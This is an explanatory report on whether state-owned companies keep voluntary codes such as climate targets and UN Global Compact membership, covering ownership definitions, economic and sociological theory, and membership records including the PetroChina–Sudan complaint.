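# Do state-owned companies keep voluntary sustainability and conduct codes?

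## State-owned companies, voluntary codes and how to tell whether a code is kept

A state-owned enterprise, or SOE, is a company that a government controls through full, majority or otherwise decisive ownership. Many SOEs have made public promises that no law required, such as to cut emissions by a certain year, refuse bribes or respect their workers' right to form a union. Such a promise is a voluntary code, whether the company calls it a charter, pledge, target or framework. The question is whether SOEs keep these promises.

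The question also applies to AI developers, because their safety frameworks began as voluntary codes. These frameworks are published policies on which dangerous capabilities the developers test for and what they will do if they find them. Public stakes in these firms are now under discussion in the United States. *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that President Trump and Senator Sanders have both expressed interest. OpenAI's chief executive has floated a public stake of 5 per cent, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

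### What counts as a state-owned company

A standard definition of a state-owned enterprise (SOE) comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, which publishes non-binding guidelines for governments that own companies. Its *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2024) defines an SOE as any undertaking that national law recognises as an enterprise and in which the state exercises ownership or control. The state has control if a state body ultimately holds most of the voting rights, or if the state has equivalent influence by other means, such as the power to appoint the chief executive or a majority of the board.

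Borderline cases have to be judged individually. A "golden share", which gives a government special rights such as a veto over certain decisions, amounts to control only if those rights reach far enough. A minority holding can count if, for example, a shareholder agreement gives the state the deciding influence. Genuine regulation does not count, however strict it is, and ownership for a limited and well-defined period after a bankruptcy normally does not either. That last exclusion is a problem for research on voluntary codes, because a rescue can bring a private company that has already made pledges into state ownership. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) describes how governments took stakes in distressed car makers, banks and airlines during crises, and how many sold them soon afterwards. Such companies may never have been SOEs in the strict sense,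 but what happened to their codes is still relevant.

The distance between a minister and a company's management varies greatly among companies that meet the definition. In a ministry-run firm, a single ministry acts as the owner and often also makes policy for the firm's industry. The public may well see such a company as part of the ministry. Of the 55 jurisdictions that the OECD compared, 15 disperse ownership among ministries in this way.

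A wholly owned company with a board also has the state as its only shareholder, but its directors stand between the government and the managers. When the state sets general expectations and leaves the decisions to those directors, this is called arm's-length ownership. The directors' independence depends partly on who chooses the chief executive, and the OECD found that this varies widely between countries. In Denmark the board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, while in Canada the government does so for virtually all parent Crown corporations, the companies it owns directly. Thai boards hold the power in principle but need government approval in practice. Ministers can therefore have very different amounts of say over what companies of the same legal form promise.

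A listed company that is majority-owned by the state also answers to outside shareholders and stock exchange rules. Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's national oil company, is the largest example.

The US government holds about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel. This is the best known of 41 corporate stakes counted by the Cato Institute, a think tank, and reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government took no seat on Intel's board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. On those facts alone, Intel is not an SOE, and a 5 per cent holding in an AI developer would not make that developer one either. But the size of a stake is only a rough guide to whether a company is an SOE. At the French oil company Maurel & Prom, shares that an investor has held for more than four years without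 interruption carry a double vote. Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises* points out that such a clause could turn a company into an SOE without any shares changing hands.

### How much of the economy this covers

The OECD counted 126 state-owned companies among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue in the 2023 edition of Fortune magazine's Global 500, up from 102 in 2017 and 34 in 2000. Together they employed some 21 million people and took in over $12 trillion a year, about 30 per cent of the revenue of the whole list. Half of them (63) work in sectors with high greenhouse gas emissions, including oil, mining, metals, power and construction, and the OECD attributes 59 per cent of the 126 companies' revenue to this half. That is one reason why so much of the evidence on state-owned companies and their promises concerns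 climate targets.

The total depends on the ownership threshold. The state holds 50 per cent or more of 114 of the 126 companies, so a 50 per cent threshold would remove 12. Fortune (2024) counted 112 companies with more than 50 per cent government ownership on the following year's list, which does not necessarily mean that state ownership had shrunk. National definitions also differ. *Building a global dataset on state-owned enterprises* (Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas, 2026) sets out a method for applying one definition firm by firm across countries. Until researchers widely use such data, two studies of "SOEs" may cover different kinds of company. The Global 500 also includes only very large companies. Municipal water companies and regional bus operators can sign codes too, but these totals provide no evidence of how they behave afterwards.

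### Who made the promise

Some voluntary codes are texts that another party maintains and a company signs. The largest example with a long public record is the UN Global Compact, whose company members pledge to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Joint industry pledges work in a similar way.

Other codes are addressed to the state as owner. A government that adheres to the OECD's guidelines for state owners accepts a non-binding recommendation about how to run its shareholdings, but the companies themselves make no commitment. The guidelines apply to a company only if the government passes them on, which it may do through an ownership policy (a published statement of why the state owns companies and what it expects of them) or through instructions to a particular board.

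A company can also set its own target. An oil company may announce that it will reach net zero emissions by 2050, with an interim target for a nearer date such as 2030. An AI developer's safety framework is also self-imposed, since the developer writes it, decides what would count as a breach and can publish a new version at any time.

The type of commitment a study examines limits what it can show. A company can rewrite its own targets, but it cannot change the ten principles of the Global Compact, which others wrote. It can only stay in the Compact, leave or be removed. A finding that SOEs rarely leave would reveal little about whether they meet their own emissions goals, and a finding that governments ignore the OECD's guidelines would not show that any company had broken a commitment.

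### Kept, weakened, dropped or decoupled

Norvik Power is an invented, wholly state-owned company that runs coal and gas plants. In 2021 it promises to halve its power stations' emissions from their 2020 level by 2030 and to publish the figures every year. Five years later, a researcher checks whether Norvik is keeping these promises.

If the promise still reads as it did in 2021, Norvik has *kept* it. That is a statement about the text and nothing more.

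Norvik has *weakened* the promise if it keeps it but with a later date, a narrower scope or softer wording. The board might move the deadline to 2035, exclude two gas plants that the company bought in 2024, or replace "will halve" with "aims to halve, subject to security of supply". The last change is the easiest to miss and possibly the most important, because one could hardly say that Norvik had broken the new target.

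The promise is *dropped* if Norvik withdraws it. Some companies announce this. Others publish a new strategy that omits the old target, and the researcher finds out only by comparing the two documents.

In the remaining case, the company still has the promise on its website, unchanged, and publishes its yearly figures on time, but it has opened a new coal unit and its emissions have risen. This is *decoupling*, also known as hollowing out, in which a company keeps a commitment on paper but does not follow it.

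Decoupling overlaps with keeping, so a researcher who compares only documents will classify a decoupled Norvik with a company that did everything it promised. The same researcher will mark down a company that openly moved its deadline to 2035 and then cut its emissions steadily, even though that company did more than Norvik to serve the promise's purpose. Researchers need dated copies of the text to detect weakening or dropping. To detect decoupling, they need a measure of conduct that does not come from the company's own account of its intentions, such as fuel burned, accidents, plants approved or money spent.

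Even with such a measure, it can be hard to judge whether a company has kept its code. Suppose Norvik closes a coal plant on schedule, but a drought then cuts hydroelectric output and Norvik has to burn more gas, so its emissions rise. It has fallen behind its target, but it followed the promise in the decisions it controlled, so "decoupled" would be the wrong word. If instead the coal plant was worn out and due to close anyway, emissions fall and the target looks safe, but the promise may have had nothing to do with it. It is therefore better to look at the choices a company made, and at what it would probably have done without the promise, than at the final number alone.

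### What could pass for an effect of ownership

Suppose the researcher's verdict on Norvik is right, and Norvik weakened its target while a private power company abroad kept an identical one. State ownership did not necessarily make the difference, because at least three other things vary along with ownership, and any of them could produce the same result.

A country's laws can make it hard to tell whether a company is keeping a voluntary code. A company that cuts its emissions under a carbon tax is obeying the law, whatever it has pledged, and private companies in the same country must do the same. In every jurisdiction for which the OECD has information, general climate laws apply equally to state-owned companies and other companies. Comparing companies within one country therefore removes much of this problem. Some of it remains, because the OECD also warns of friction within government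 when a regulator brings a case against a company that the government controls.

Comparisons across countries are riskier than they look because large SOEs are concentrated in China, which has 86 of the 126 on the 2023 list. Heimer and Rapp (2022) counted only three majority or entirely government-owned US companies on the previous year's list. A study that compares the world's biggest state-owned companies with its biggest private ones is largely comparing China with the United States, and could easily mistake the effects of law, politics or the stage of economic development for effects of ownership.

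Industry also affects the comparison. An insurance company can keep a promise to halve its emissions at little expense, but an oil producer may have to give up its main business to do so. Since half of the largest SOEs work in high-emission sectors, a raw comparison with private companies in general could show SOEs breaking more climate promises even if ownership had no effect. The fair comparison for a state oil company is a private oil company, preferably one with similar reserves and costs.

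The remaining one is whether a company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Listed companies have disclosure rules to meet and outside investors to satisfy, and the OECD observes that these tend to improve corporate governance. Of the 126 large SOEs, 91 are unlisted. If unlisted companies let their codes lapse more often, SOEs as a group will appear unreliable for a reason that an unlisted family firm might share. Listing and country also tangle together. Seventy-nine of the 86 Chinese SOEs are unlisted, which leaves only 12 unlisted companies among the other 40. (Even this is untidy, because a state-owned parent can be unlisted while the subsidiary that actually signs the pledge trades in Hong Kong.)

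Listing also distorts the evidence because listed companies are the ones researchers can see. The OECD found that 92 per cent of a sample of 479 listed SOEs disclosed information on sustainability in 2022. Listed companies have the most reason to disclose, so this figure should not be applied to the rest of the state sector.

The available evidence addresses these difficulties unevenly. Membership records of the Global Compact show which companies joined, which failed to file the required yearly report and which were removed for it, so they are good for detecting dropped commitments but reveal little about decoupling. Surveys of governments show whether states wrote the guidelines they had accepted into their own ownership policies, which is evidence about the owner rather than the company. Statistical comparisons of state-owned and private firms can control for country, industry and listing,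 and some measure conduct directly, but they usually have to group very different forms of state ownership into a single category.

Company histories offer more detail on fewer cases. Successive versions of a climate target show exactly what a company changed and when, so they are the best source on how targets are weakened. But if the state owned the company throughout, ownership alone cannot explain why the target changed when it did. Companies that move between private and state ownership come closest to a direct test, because the same business and the same pledge can be compared under two owners. However, a purchase or rescue often also brings new managers, new money and a new strategy, and any of these could have changed the pledge.

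## Reasons to expect state ownership to strengthen or weaken a voluntary code

Companies that keep a costly voluntary code for years usually do so because someone gives them an incentive. For private companies, that is mostly investors and customers. Under state ownership, investors matter less and politicians matter more, which could either protect a code or undermine it. Most of the relevant theory is about other subjects, such as pollution law or loss-making factories, so applying it to codes requires further inference.

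### Codes as clubs

Economists use the word "club" for an arrangement, such as a golf club or toll bridge, that provides something only to its members and can serve one more member without leaving less for the rest. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, apply the idea to voluntary environmental programmes. Members do more for the environment than the law requires, and in return they may use the programme's name. The name is valuable because customers, investors and regulators who want to favour cleaner companies often cannot tell which companies those are.

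A voluntary code works only if members get a benefit that outsiders lack, since otherwise companies have no reason to join. Its organisers also have to catch or remove free riders, the companies that use the code's name without doing the work, because customers learn nothing from a name that any polluter can display. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as the available tools. In the studies they review, ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, brought modest improvements in several countries, while the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no discernible effect on its members' environmental performance.

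Many codes fit this theory poorly. A target that a company sets for itself does not belong to a club, and Potoski and Prakash argue that outsiders have less reason to believe it, because the company can change it alone and outsiders may be unable to observe the company's performance. *The strength of weakness pseudo clubs in the climate regime* (2020) uses the term "pseudo-clubs" for climate initiatives that have unclear membership and offer members little that outsiders do not also get. Potoski and Prakash describe the UN Global Compact as a learning network, in which companies learn norms from one another, although it removes companies that fail to report.

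Membership may also benefit a company only by helping it avoid punishment. Potoski and Prakash suggest that investors might not reward a chemical company for joining a programme but might still penalise it for staying out once its competitors have joined. If the state buys out those investors, a company that stayed in only to avoid the penalty loses its reason to stay.

### What a state owner can add

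Governments can accept lower profits than private shareholders would, but this helps a code only if the government wants what the code requires. Most state-owned companies have goals besides profit, such as employment, innovation or social stability, according to *A review of the internationalization of state-owned firms and sovereign wealth funds* (Cuervo-Cazurra, Grosman and Megginson, 2022). A private board has to justify the cost of a code to shareholders who could invest elsewhere, whereas a minister can accept a smaller dividend in return for cleaner power stations. The minister could also accept a smaller dividend to protect jobs in a coal mine.

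Governments also care how their companies look abroad. Cuervo-Cazurra and colleagues list diplomatic influence among the purposes of state investment in other countries, and a company that foreigners suspect of serving its government has good reason to show that it follows international rules. Membership of a programme is most valuable to companies with few other ways to prove themselves. Potoski and Prakash give the example of exporters in countries that enforce environmental law weakly. They also report that Chinese government agencies have persuaded companies to join global programmes such as ISO 14001. However, foreign audiences mostly see the membership list and the yearly report, so a government that wants only the reputation can settle for having its companies join and report.

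A government may also be able to order its company to comply with a code. Cuervo-Cazurra and colleagues describe several ways for governments to impose their preferences without the agreement of other shareholders. A government can write required results into a performance contract, attach an industrial policy to loans from state banks, apply informal pressure through officials who issue permits, or use administrative channels such as the Communist Party's in China. It can use these methods even if investors and customers do not care about the code. But the next minister can use the same methods to order the company not to follow it. Political support and political hostility both affect a code less when the state owns the company at arm's length.

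State ownership can also make a broken pledge politically embarrassing. The public blames a private company for breaking a pledge, but when a state-owned company breaks one, the opposition can blame the minister. This gives the minister a reason to prevent breaches, which no private shareholder has, but also a reason to hide them. In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev argues that officials who supervise failing state companies prefer to keep them afloat and gamble on a recovery, because privatising them would mean recognising the loss and their own failure. Guriev writes about financial losses, but an official who expects blame for a broken pledge faces a similar choice, and may think it safer to soften the wording or say nothing than to announce that the company is giving up its target.

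### What a state owner can take away

A company that the state owns outright has no outside shareholders who could sell in protest, and no bidder can threaten to buy it and replace its managers. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) cites research showing that violating environmental law can cost private firms more in lost market share and shareholder value than the penalty itself. But state support shields a company's board from financial pressure, as Cuervo-Cazurra and colleagues observe.

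This argument applies less to a listed company in which the state owns only a majority of the shares. It also assumes that investors favour the code. Shareholders in an oil company may want more drilling and press the board to abandon its emissions target. A state owner that prevents them from doing so protects the target.

The government that owns a company usually regulates it too, which creates a second difficulty. Konisky and Teodoro propose that an organisation obeys a rule if it expects to lose less by complying than by violating. They argue that public ownership increases the burden of complying and reduces the expected penalty for violating. A public body's managers must win political support for higher charges or new equipment, while a private firm can more easily pass the expense on to customers. Regulators also hesitate to punish a public body, because they may depend on its services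 or see its managers as fellow public servants. They know, too, that it has allies in the legislature. Such allies helped the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal power company, obtain an exemption for its Tellico Dam after it lost in court. A fine takes money from the public that the regulator serves, and regulators cannot realistically threaten to close a city's only water supplier.

Konisky and Teodoro found more violations at government-owned US power plants, hospitals and water utilities than at privately owned ones. They studied binding law, and regulators don't enforce voluntary codes, so the finding applies to codes only indirectly. Regulators sometimes treat members of a voluntary programme more gently. Potoski and Prakash cite a study of 33/50, a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which inspection rates fell by 6.6 per cent for participants and rose by 8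 per cent for other firms. A state-owned company that regulators already treat gently has little to gain from this reward. The reward may not attract many other companies either, since Nash found that the government-run programmes offering the most regulatory relief tended to have the fewest members. A government can also reduce the conflict of interest between owning and regulating a company by giving the two roles to separate bodies, although both still belong to the same state.

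Ministers also change, and their goals change with them. Cuervo-Cazurra and colleagues report that governments replace the boards of state-owned companies frequently, following election cycles rather than performance. A climate target for 2040 might have to last through four or five governments. Private companies also change chief executives and strategies, so the risk is specific to state ownership only where politics is less stable than business. If every major party supports a code, elections pose little threat to it.

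The last argument concerns the threat of bankruptcy. The economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for the position of a firm that expects someone else, typically the state, to cover its overspending. According to Kornai's *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), the constraint is softer the more likely the rescue seems. Such a firm need not worry much about a fine or a lost customer. The Anti-Corruption Portal's *Countering Corruption in State-Owned Companies*, which summarises an OECD report, describes a related belief that a state-owned company is "too public to fail", because it does not face the same threat of bankruptcy or forced takeover as a private one.

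A minister can dismiss the managers of a state-owned company, and prosecutors can charge them with bribery, even if the company itself cannot fail. The soft budget constraint can either weaken or strengthen a code, since a treasury that covers fines can also cover the expense of keeping the code. The effect depends on which kind of overspending the owner tolerates.

### Keeping the rule and shielding the work

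Decoupling theory comes from sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and departments because society regards them as proper, whether or not they are useful. Adopting them gives an organisation legitimacy, which helps it get money and survive. But the rules are general and don't fit the details of daily work, so applying them strictly would disrupt it. The organisation therefore keeps the rules and lets the work go on as before. It also keeps inspection minimal or ceremonial, because a serious inspection would document the gap between the rules and the work.

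Meyer and Rowan consider whether an organisation could respond to the conflict more honestly, by admitting that its rules do not suit its work or by conceding that things are unsatisfactory now and promising reform. Either response would reduce its legitimacy. By the same logic, the invented company Norvik Power would lose more legitimacy by openly moving its deadline than by quietly missing it.

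Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling where output is hard to judge and where survival depends more on official acceptance than on efficiency. Many of their examples are schools, hospitals and government agencies, but they do not claim that public bodies decouple more than private companies. They mention Lockheed and Penn Central, two American companies that survived bankruptcy "by becoming partially components of the state". State ownership can increase the need for legitimacy and reduce the number of outsiders with the power to check whether a company keeps its code. These effects should matter less for a power station's metered emissions than for union rights at a distant supplier, which are much harder to observe.

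However, Potoski and Prakash point out that a programme companies set up to ward off regulation may later become a serious effort. Even a compliance department created for show employs people who may take the job seriously.

### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these arguments interact. Keeping a code costs a private power company 10 a year and brings it 7 from investors and 4 from customers. The company gains 1 overall, so it keeps the code. The state then buys the company, and the investor benefit falls to 2. The new owner can raise the benefit, for example by rewarding managers who meet the code, or lower it by penalising them for the expense.

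| Situation | Cost | Investors | Customers | Owner | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | −10 | 7 | 4 | none | +1 |
| State owner with no view of the code | −10 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Code fits state policy | −10 | 2 | 4 | +6 | +2 |
| Code conflicts with state policy | −10 | 2 | 4 | −6 | −10 |

The code is slightly safer than before under a sympathetic government and far less safe under a hostile one. Under a government with no view on the code, it becomes a burden even if the government does nothing against it, because the investors who made it worthwhile have gone. The state would have to add more than 4 to make up for their absence.

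Governments also change. If each has an independent 0.8 chance of favouring the code, and one hostile government is enough to end it, the code survives three governments in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If instead a government that follows a favourable one has a 0.95 chance of being favourable too, perhaps because the parties broadly agree, the probability rises to 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.72. The code would not necessarily have done better under private ownership, because investors' tastes change too, and the private company drops the code as soon as the investor benefit falls from 7 to below 6.

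The model leaves out the possibility that a company weakens its code. If the company with the indifferent owner halves the code's scope and so its cost, and investors and customers do not notice, its net rises from −4 to +1. The model also leaves out decoupling, in which a company reports on its code without following it. Suppose the yearly report costs 2 of the 10 and outsiders cannot see whether the company spends the other 8. A private company that only writes the report gains 9, and a state-owned one gains 4 even under a hostile minister, provided the minister objects only to the real spending. Whether a code changes conduct under either owner therefore depends heavily on whether anyone checks. The model also treats the government as a single actor, although an environment ministry and a finance ministry may want different things. It leaves out managers who believe in the code, and steps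 that no later government can cheaply undo, such as demolishing a coal plant.

### Predictions that the evidence can test

- State-owned companies keep codes that suit their government's policy longer than similar private companies do, and give up conflicting codes sooner. The average difference across all codes could then be close to zero even if ownership matters a great deal.
- State-owned companies revise their codes more often after a change of government or minister, and this pattern is stronger than among private companies in the same country and industry. It should be weak where the state owns at arm's length.
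- State-owned companies with outside shareholders treat their codes much as private companies do. Wholly owned ones differ more, in either direction.
- Among state-owned companies, unchanged promises with contrary conduct are more common than open withdrawals, especially where conduct is hard to measure.
- If state-owned companies join the Global Compact mainly for legitimacy, they file their yearly reports at least as reliably as private members do. If they fear penalties less, they file less reliably and the Compact removes them more often.
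- When a state takes over a company that already has a code, the code moves towards the new owner's policy, and it lapses if the owner takes no interest. Targets that the company wrote for itself change sooner than memberships that outsiders police.

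## Membership records of the UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact publishes a page on every company that has joined, with its joining date, its yearly reports and, if it has left, a reason. Few voluntary codes publish such detailed records. According to the UN Global Compact's *Company Information* pages, over 20,000 businesses take part, including state-owned oil, power and nuclear companies on several continents. The records can show whether state-owned companies stay in the Compact, but not whether they follow its principles.

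### How companies join, report and leave

A company, state-owned or not, joins by sending the UN Secretary-General a letter in which its chief executive commits it to the ten principles. Compact staff then check the applicant against databases and consult the Compact's local network. They may reject a company under the UN Global Compact's *Joining Policy* (2024) over allegations or findings of abuse serious enough to harm the Compact's reputation. The UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook*, which also contains the delisting rules for companies, excludes tobacco manufacturers, makers of landmines and cluster bombs, and any applicant under UN sanctions.

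After that, the company must submit one document a year, the Communication on Progress. The UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy*, last updated in March 2024, gives businesses from 1 April to 31 July to submit it. It consists of a statement of continued support from the company's most senior executive and an online questionnaire about what the company has done on the ten principles and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A company can send its own sustainability report instead of the questionnaire. The Compact posts the submission on the company's page.

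The UN Global Compact publicly labels a company "non-communicating" if it misses the 31 July reporting deadline. The company can clear the label by filing a complete report by 31 December. If it does not, the Compact delists it on 1 January, and it may no longer use the Compact's name or logo. Petrobras Biocombustível, a biofuel subsidiary of Brazil's state-controlled oil company, joined in August 2024 and became non-communicating when it missed the July 2025 deadline. The Compact later restored its active status.

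Members may also leave at any time by writing to the Compact and giving their reasons. The register labels them "delisted" too, along with companies that have merged into another firm and subsidiaries whose parent now reports for them. A researcher who counts every delisting as a broken commitment will therefore include some mergers and changes in reporting arrangements.

To rejoin, a company must have its chief executive write to the Secretary-General again, explaining why the company lost its place and what it has corrected. The company must also file a valid report and pass a background review. The rules set no waiting period for a company that only failed to report. The Compact generally recommends waiting at least three years if it removed the company after an admission or a guilty verdict, or if the company withdrew because it could not live up to the principles.

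Potoski and Prakash list audits, disclosure and sanctions among the tools against free riders. The Compact's yearly procedure includes disclosure and a sanction but no audit. It sanctions companies that fail to report, whatever their conduct.

### Removals since 2006

In October 2006 the Compact removed 335 companies in one go, under a rule that made a company "inactive" once it had missed two yearly deadlines in a row. The names in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *335 Companies Delisted as Part of Quality Drive* include Air India, the Chinese oil company Sinopec and Svyazinvest, a Russian telecoms holding. Governments controlled all three at the time, so state backing did not save a company that failed to report. (FC Barcelona went as well.)

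CSRwire dates the delisting policy itself to January 2008, when the Compact removed another 394 companies. Moody-Stuart (2009), then vice-chair of the Compact's board, wrote in *Sir Mark Moody-Stuart replies to NGO letter to UN Global Compact* that by February 2009 the Compact had delisted over 900 of the roughly 6,000 companies that had ever registered, or about 15 per cent. In October 2009 the Compact announced a total of 1,005, which Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008* counts from 2008 onwards. These totals do not all start from the same date, so the differences between them are not reliable yearly figures.

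Removal rates varied considerably afterwards. The Compact expelled 99 companies in the first half of 2013, 3 per cent of the 3,288 participants that had a report due in those six months, according to 3BL Media's *UN Global Compact Expels 99 Companies in First Half of 2013* (2013). Only 2,233 companies submitted a report in that period, which suggests that several hundred others were late and kept their place. In the second half of 2014 the Compact removed 372 companies, about 10 per cent of those due to report, bringing the year's total to 657, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*.

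The UN Global Compact's latest *Delisted Participants* list has 19,165 names, nearly as many as there are businesses in the Compact today. An earlier list, which covered only participants removed for failing to report, had 16,107. Both totals include charities, associations and other non-business members as well as companies. Rasche (2016) noticed that more than 2,300 non-business members, almost 43 per cent of all such members, disappeared from the Compact's count within a month, apparently because they had not filed the report required under a 2013 rule.

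The list gives each participant's name, sector, type, country and date of removal, but not its ownership. The totals above don't separate state-owned companies either, so their removal rate can't be taken directly from the published figures. Someone would have to match thousands of names to ownership data and then compare companies of similar size, because small firms seem to dominate the removals. In three ten-name extracts from the list, 19 of the 22 businesses were small or medium-sized, though the extracts are not a random sample. Without accounting for size, big state-owned companies could look more reliable than the average member simply because they employ people to write reports.

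### Who joins

Some research on joining the Compact does separate state-owned firms from private ones. Dau, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Does global integration stimulate corporate citizenship?*, use Compact membership to measure whether a firm has adopted standards of social responsibility. They propose that firms are more likely to join if their country takes part in trade agreements and if its government regulates well. They also argue that trade agreements encourage state-owned firms to join more than they encourage private ones.

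The argument is plausible because governments sign trade agreements, and their own companies are closest to them. Northeastern University's *State-owned enterprises navigate global agreements*, a summary of the research, advises policymakers to use these companies' desire for legitimacy and reputation and their close relationship with the state. Much the same motive is behind the prediction that state-owned members will file their reports at least as reliably as private ones.

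But state-owned firms could respond more strongly to trade agreements than private firms and still be less likely to belong to the Compact. If a new agreement raised membership from 2 to 4 per cent among state-owned firms and from 5 to 6 per cent among private firms, the increase in percentage points would be twice as large for state-owned firms, but their membership rate would still be lower. Companies that do join may not stay. A company that joined because its government wanted to look like a good trading partner may leave once the government loses interest.

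### Ten state-owned companies in the register

The table covers ten companies that governments control directly or through a parent company. Nine of the rows come from the register. The history of ORLEN, a Polish fuel company, comes from Indian Chemical News' *ORLEN rejoins the UN Global Compact* (2024).

| Company | Joined | Status and next report due | Lapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor (Norway) | July 2000 | Active, July 2026 | None: a report every year from 2004 to 2025 | UN Global Compact |
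| Eskom (South Africa) | July 2000 | Active, July 2026 | No report in 2005, 2018, 2020 or 2022 | UN Global Compact |
| ORLEN (Poland) | 2003 | Member again since November 2024 | Withdrew in about 2019 | Indian Chemical News |
| Petrobras (Brazil) | November 2003 | Active, July 2026 | Asked for more time in 2016; filed its 2023 report in February 2024 | UN Global Compact |
| PetroChina (China) | August 2007 | Delisted; last report due December 2023 | Removed as "Non-responsive" | UN Global Compact |
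| Vattenfall (Sweden) | July 2008 | Active, July 2027 | None at present | UN Global Compact |
| Gazprom Neft (Russia) | August 2020 | Non-communicating, August 2024 | One report only, in August 2021 | UN Global Compact |
| Rosatom (Russia) | October 2020 | Active, July 2027 | None at present | UN Global Compact |
| Zarubezhneft (Russia) | December 2021 | Active, July 2027 | None at present | UN Global Compact |
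| Transpetro (Brazil) | October 2023 | Active, July 2026 | None at present | UN Global Compact |

The due dates show roughly how recent each entry is, and Gazprom Neft's date is the earliest. If Gazprom Neft has filed nothing since, the rules would have led to its removal. "None at present" means only that the company is up to date now, and it may have been late in the past.

Eight of the ten companies are members in good standing. The ten are prominent companies chosen for their size and their spread across countries, so this share is not a retention rate. It does show that a company can stay in the Compact through decades of government ownership. Equinor, for example, has reported through every change of Norwegian government since 2004.

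A larger study could not rely on the register's ownership field to identify state-controlled companies. The field lists Equinor, Petrobras, PetroChina and Gazprom Neft as "Publicly Listed", although a state controls all four. It lists Eskom, Vattenfall, Rosatom, Zarubezhneft and Transpetro as state-owned. Of the companies here, a search for "State-owned" would find only those five, all of them active, and would miss PetroChina and Gazprom Neft, which have the worst records. State-owned members would therefore appear more reliable than they are.

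Companies can also report fairly late and keep their active status. Eskom let four calendar years pass without a report and is still a member. PetroChina's final deadline was 31 December 2023. If Eskom and Petrobras had the same deadline, Eskom met it with ten days to spare and Petrobras missed it by two months, yet only PetroChina lost its membership. The reason on its page, "Non-responsive", is not among the grounds in the delisting rules. PetroChina most likely stopped filing, but the entry does not show whether it decided to leave or just neglected the paperwork.

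Russia allows a rough comparison of private and state-owned companies within one country and, mostly, one industry. Lukoil, a private oil company, joined the UN Global Compact in June 2008, and the Compact lists it as active, with its next report due in July 2027. State-owned Zarubezhneft has the same status. According to Rosneft's *ESG ratings* page, the company, which the state also controls, has belonged since 2010 and reported in 2023. Gazprom Neft is the exception. These are too few companies to suggest that ownership made the difference.

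ORLEN is the most interesting case for the theory because it left the Compact and later rejoined. A company statement in Indian Chemical News calls the reasons for its withdrawal "unclear and difficult to understand". ORLEN rejoined within a year of Poland's change of government in December 2023, which fits the prediction that state-owned companies revise their codes after such a change. The withdrawal fits less well because it came in about 2019, midway through the previous government's time in office. ORLEN also said it rejoined because of what membership signals to investors and business partners, a reason that a private company would have too.

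### Complaints of serious abuse

The Compact has a separate procedure for allegations that a member has committed "systematic or egregious" abuse of the principles. Anyone can raise such an allegation in writing, after which the UN Global Compact policy provides for these steps:

1. The Compact's office discards allegations that are plainly frivolous.
2. It asks the company to send written comments to whoever raised the matter, with a copy to the office, and to report any action it takes.
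3. If the company refuses to engage within two months, the office may mark it non-communicating. A company that stays silent for a year loses its membership.
4. If the company does engage, the office may mediate, bring in the Compact's national network, or refer the matter to a UN agency or to the Compact's board.
5. As a last resort the office may delist the company, provided that a company representative has admitted the abuse or a court or similar body has found the company guilty.

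The office also reserves a broader right to remove a company whose presence damages the Compact's reputation. The parties are not supposed to discuss a matter in public until it is resolved, unless there has been an admission or a guilty finding. The human rights federation FIDH notes in *What is the Global Compact?* that the board insisted on the word "matter" instead of "complaint" to avoid raising false expectations.

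A company can therefore do much to protect its membership by answering the Compact's letters. Requiring an admission or a verdict may also favour state-owned companies. If prosecutors are as reluctant to punish public bodies as the regulators that Konisky and Teodoro describe, fewer cases against state-owned companies will reach a verdict.

### PetroChina and Sudan, 2008–09

The best-documented test of the procedure involved PetroChina, the publicly traded arm of the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC). PetroChina joined the Compact in August 2007, when CNPC was a major oil partner of Sudan's government. That government was fighting a war in the western region of Darfur in which vast numbers of civilians died.

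Investors Against Genocide, based in Boston, and SOMO, a Dutch research centre on multinational companies, led the complaint. CSRwire's *NGOs to Further Challenge UN Global Compact to Uphold its "Integrity Measures"* (2009) gives their chronology. In May 2008 they and more than 80 other groups asked the Compact to use its influence with PetroChina. At a meeting in August, Compact staff asked them to hold back a formal complaint until the Compact had launched a network of members in Sudan. The network was launched in Khartoum on 1 December. Two weeks later the groups filed their complaint, and the Compact's office emailed them the same day asking them to withdraw it. They refused and made the complaint public. By then, according to CSRwire's *Petrochina Accused of Complicity in Genocide by Over 80 Civil Society Organizations*, they had spent seven months in private talks with the Compact and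 had heard nothing from PetroChina.

The complaint was based on PetroChina's tie to its parent company. It alleged that PetroChina had failed to respect human rights and had not taken proper care to avoid violations, according to the excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Global Compact complaint against PetroChina*. The groups asked the Compact to apply its procedure and to remove PetroChina if there was no satisfactory result within three months.

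Georg Kell, who ran the Compact's office, replied in January 2009 that it would not treat the matter "as an integrity issue of an individual company". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Global Compact Office Responds to NGO Letter* reprints part of his reply. Kell argued that the same allegations could apply to many companies in conflict zones. He also said the campaigners had picked PetroChina largely because it had joined the Compact, a step that he said a learning initiative should welcome. He had passed their letters to PetroChina and CNPC. The campaigners answered that membership was exactly the reason to hold a company to the principles.

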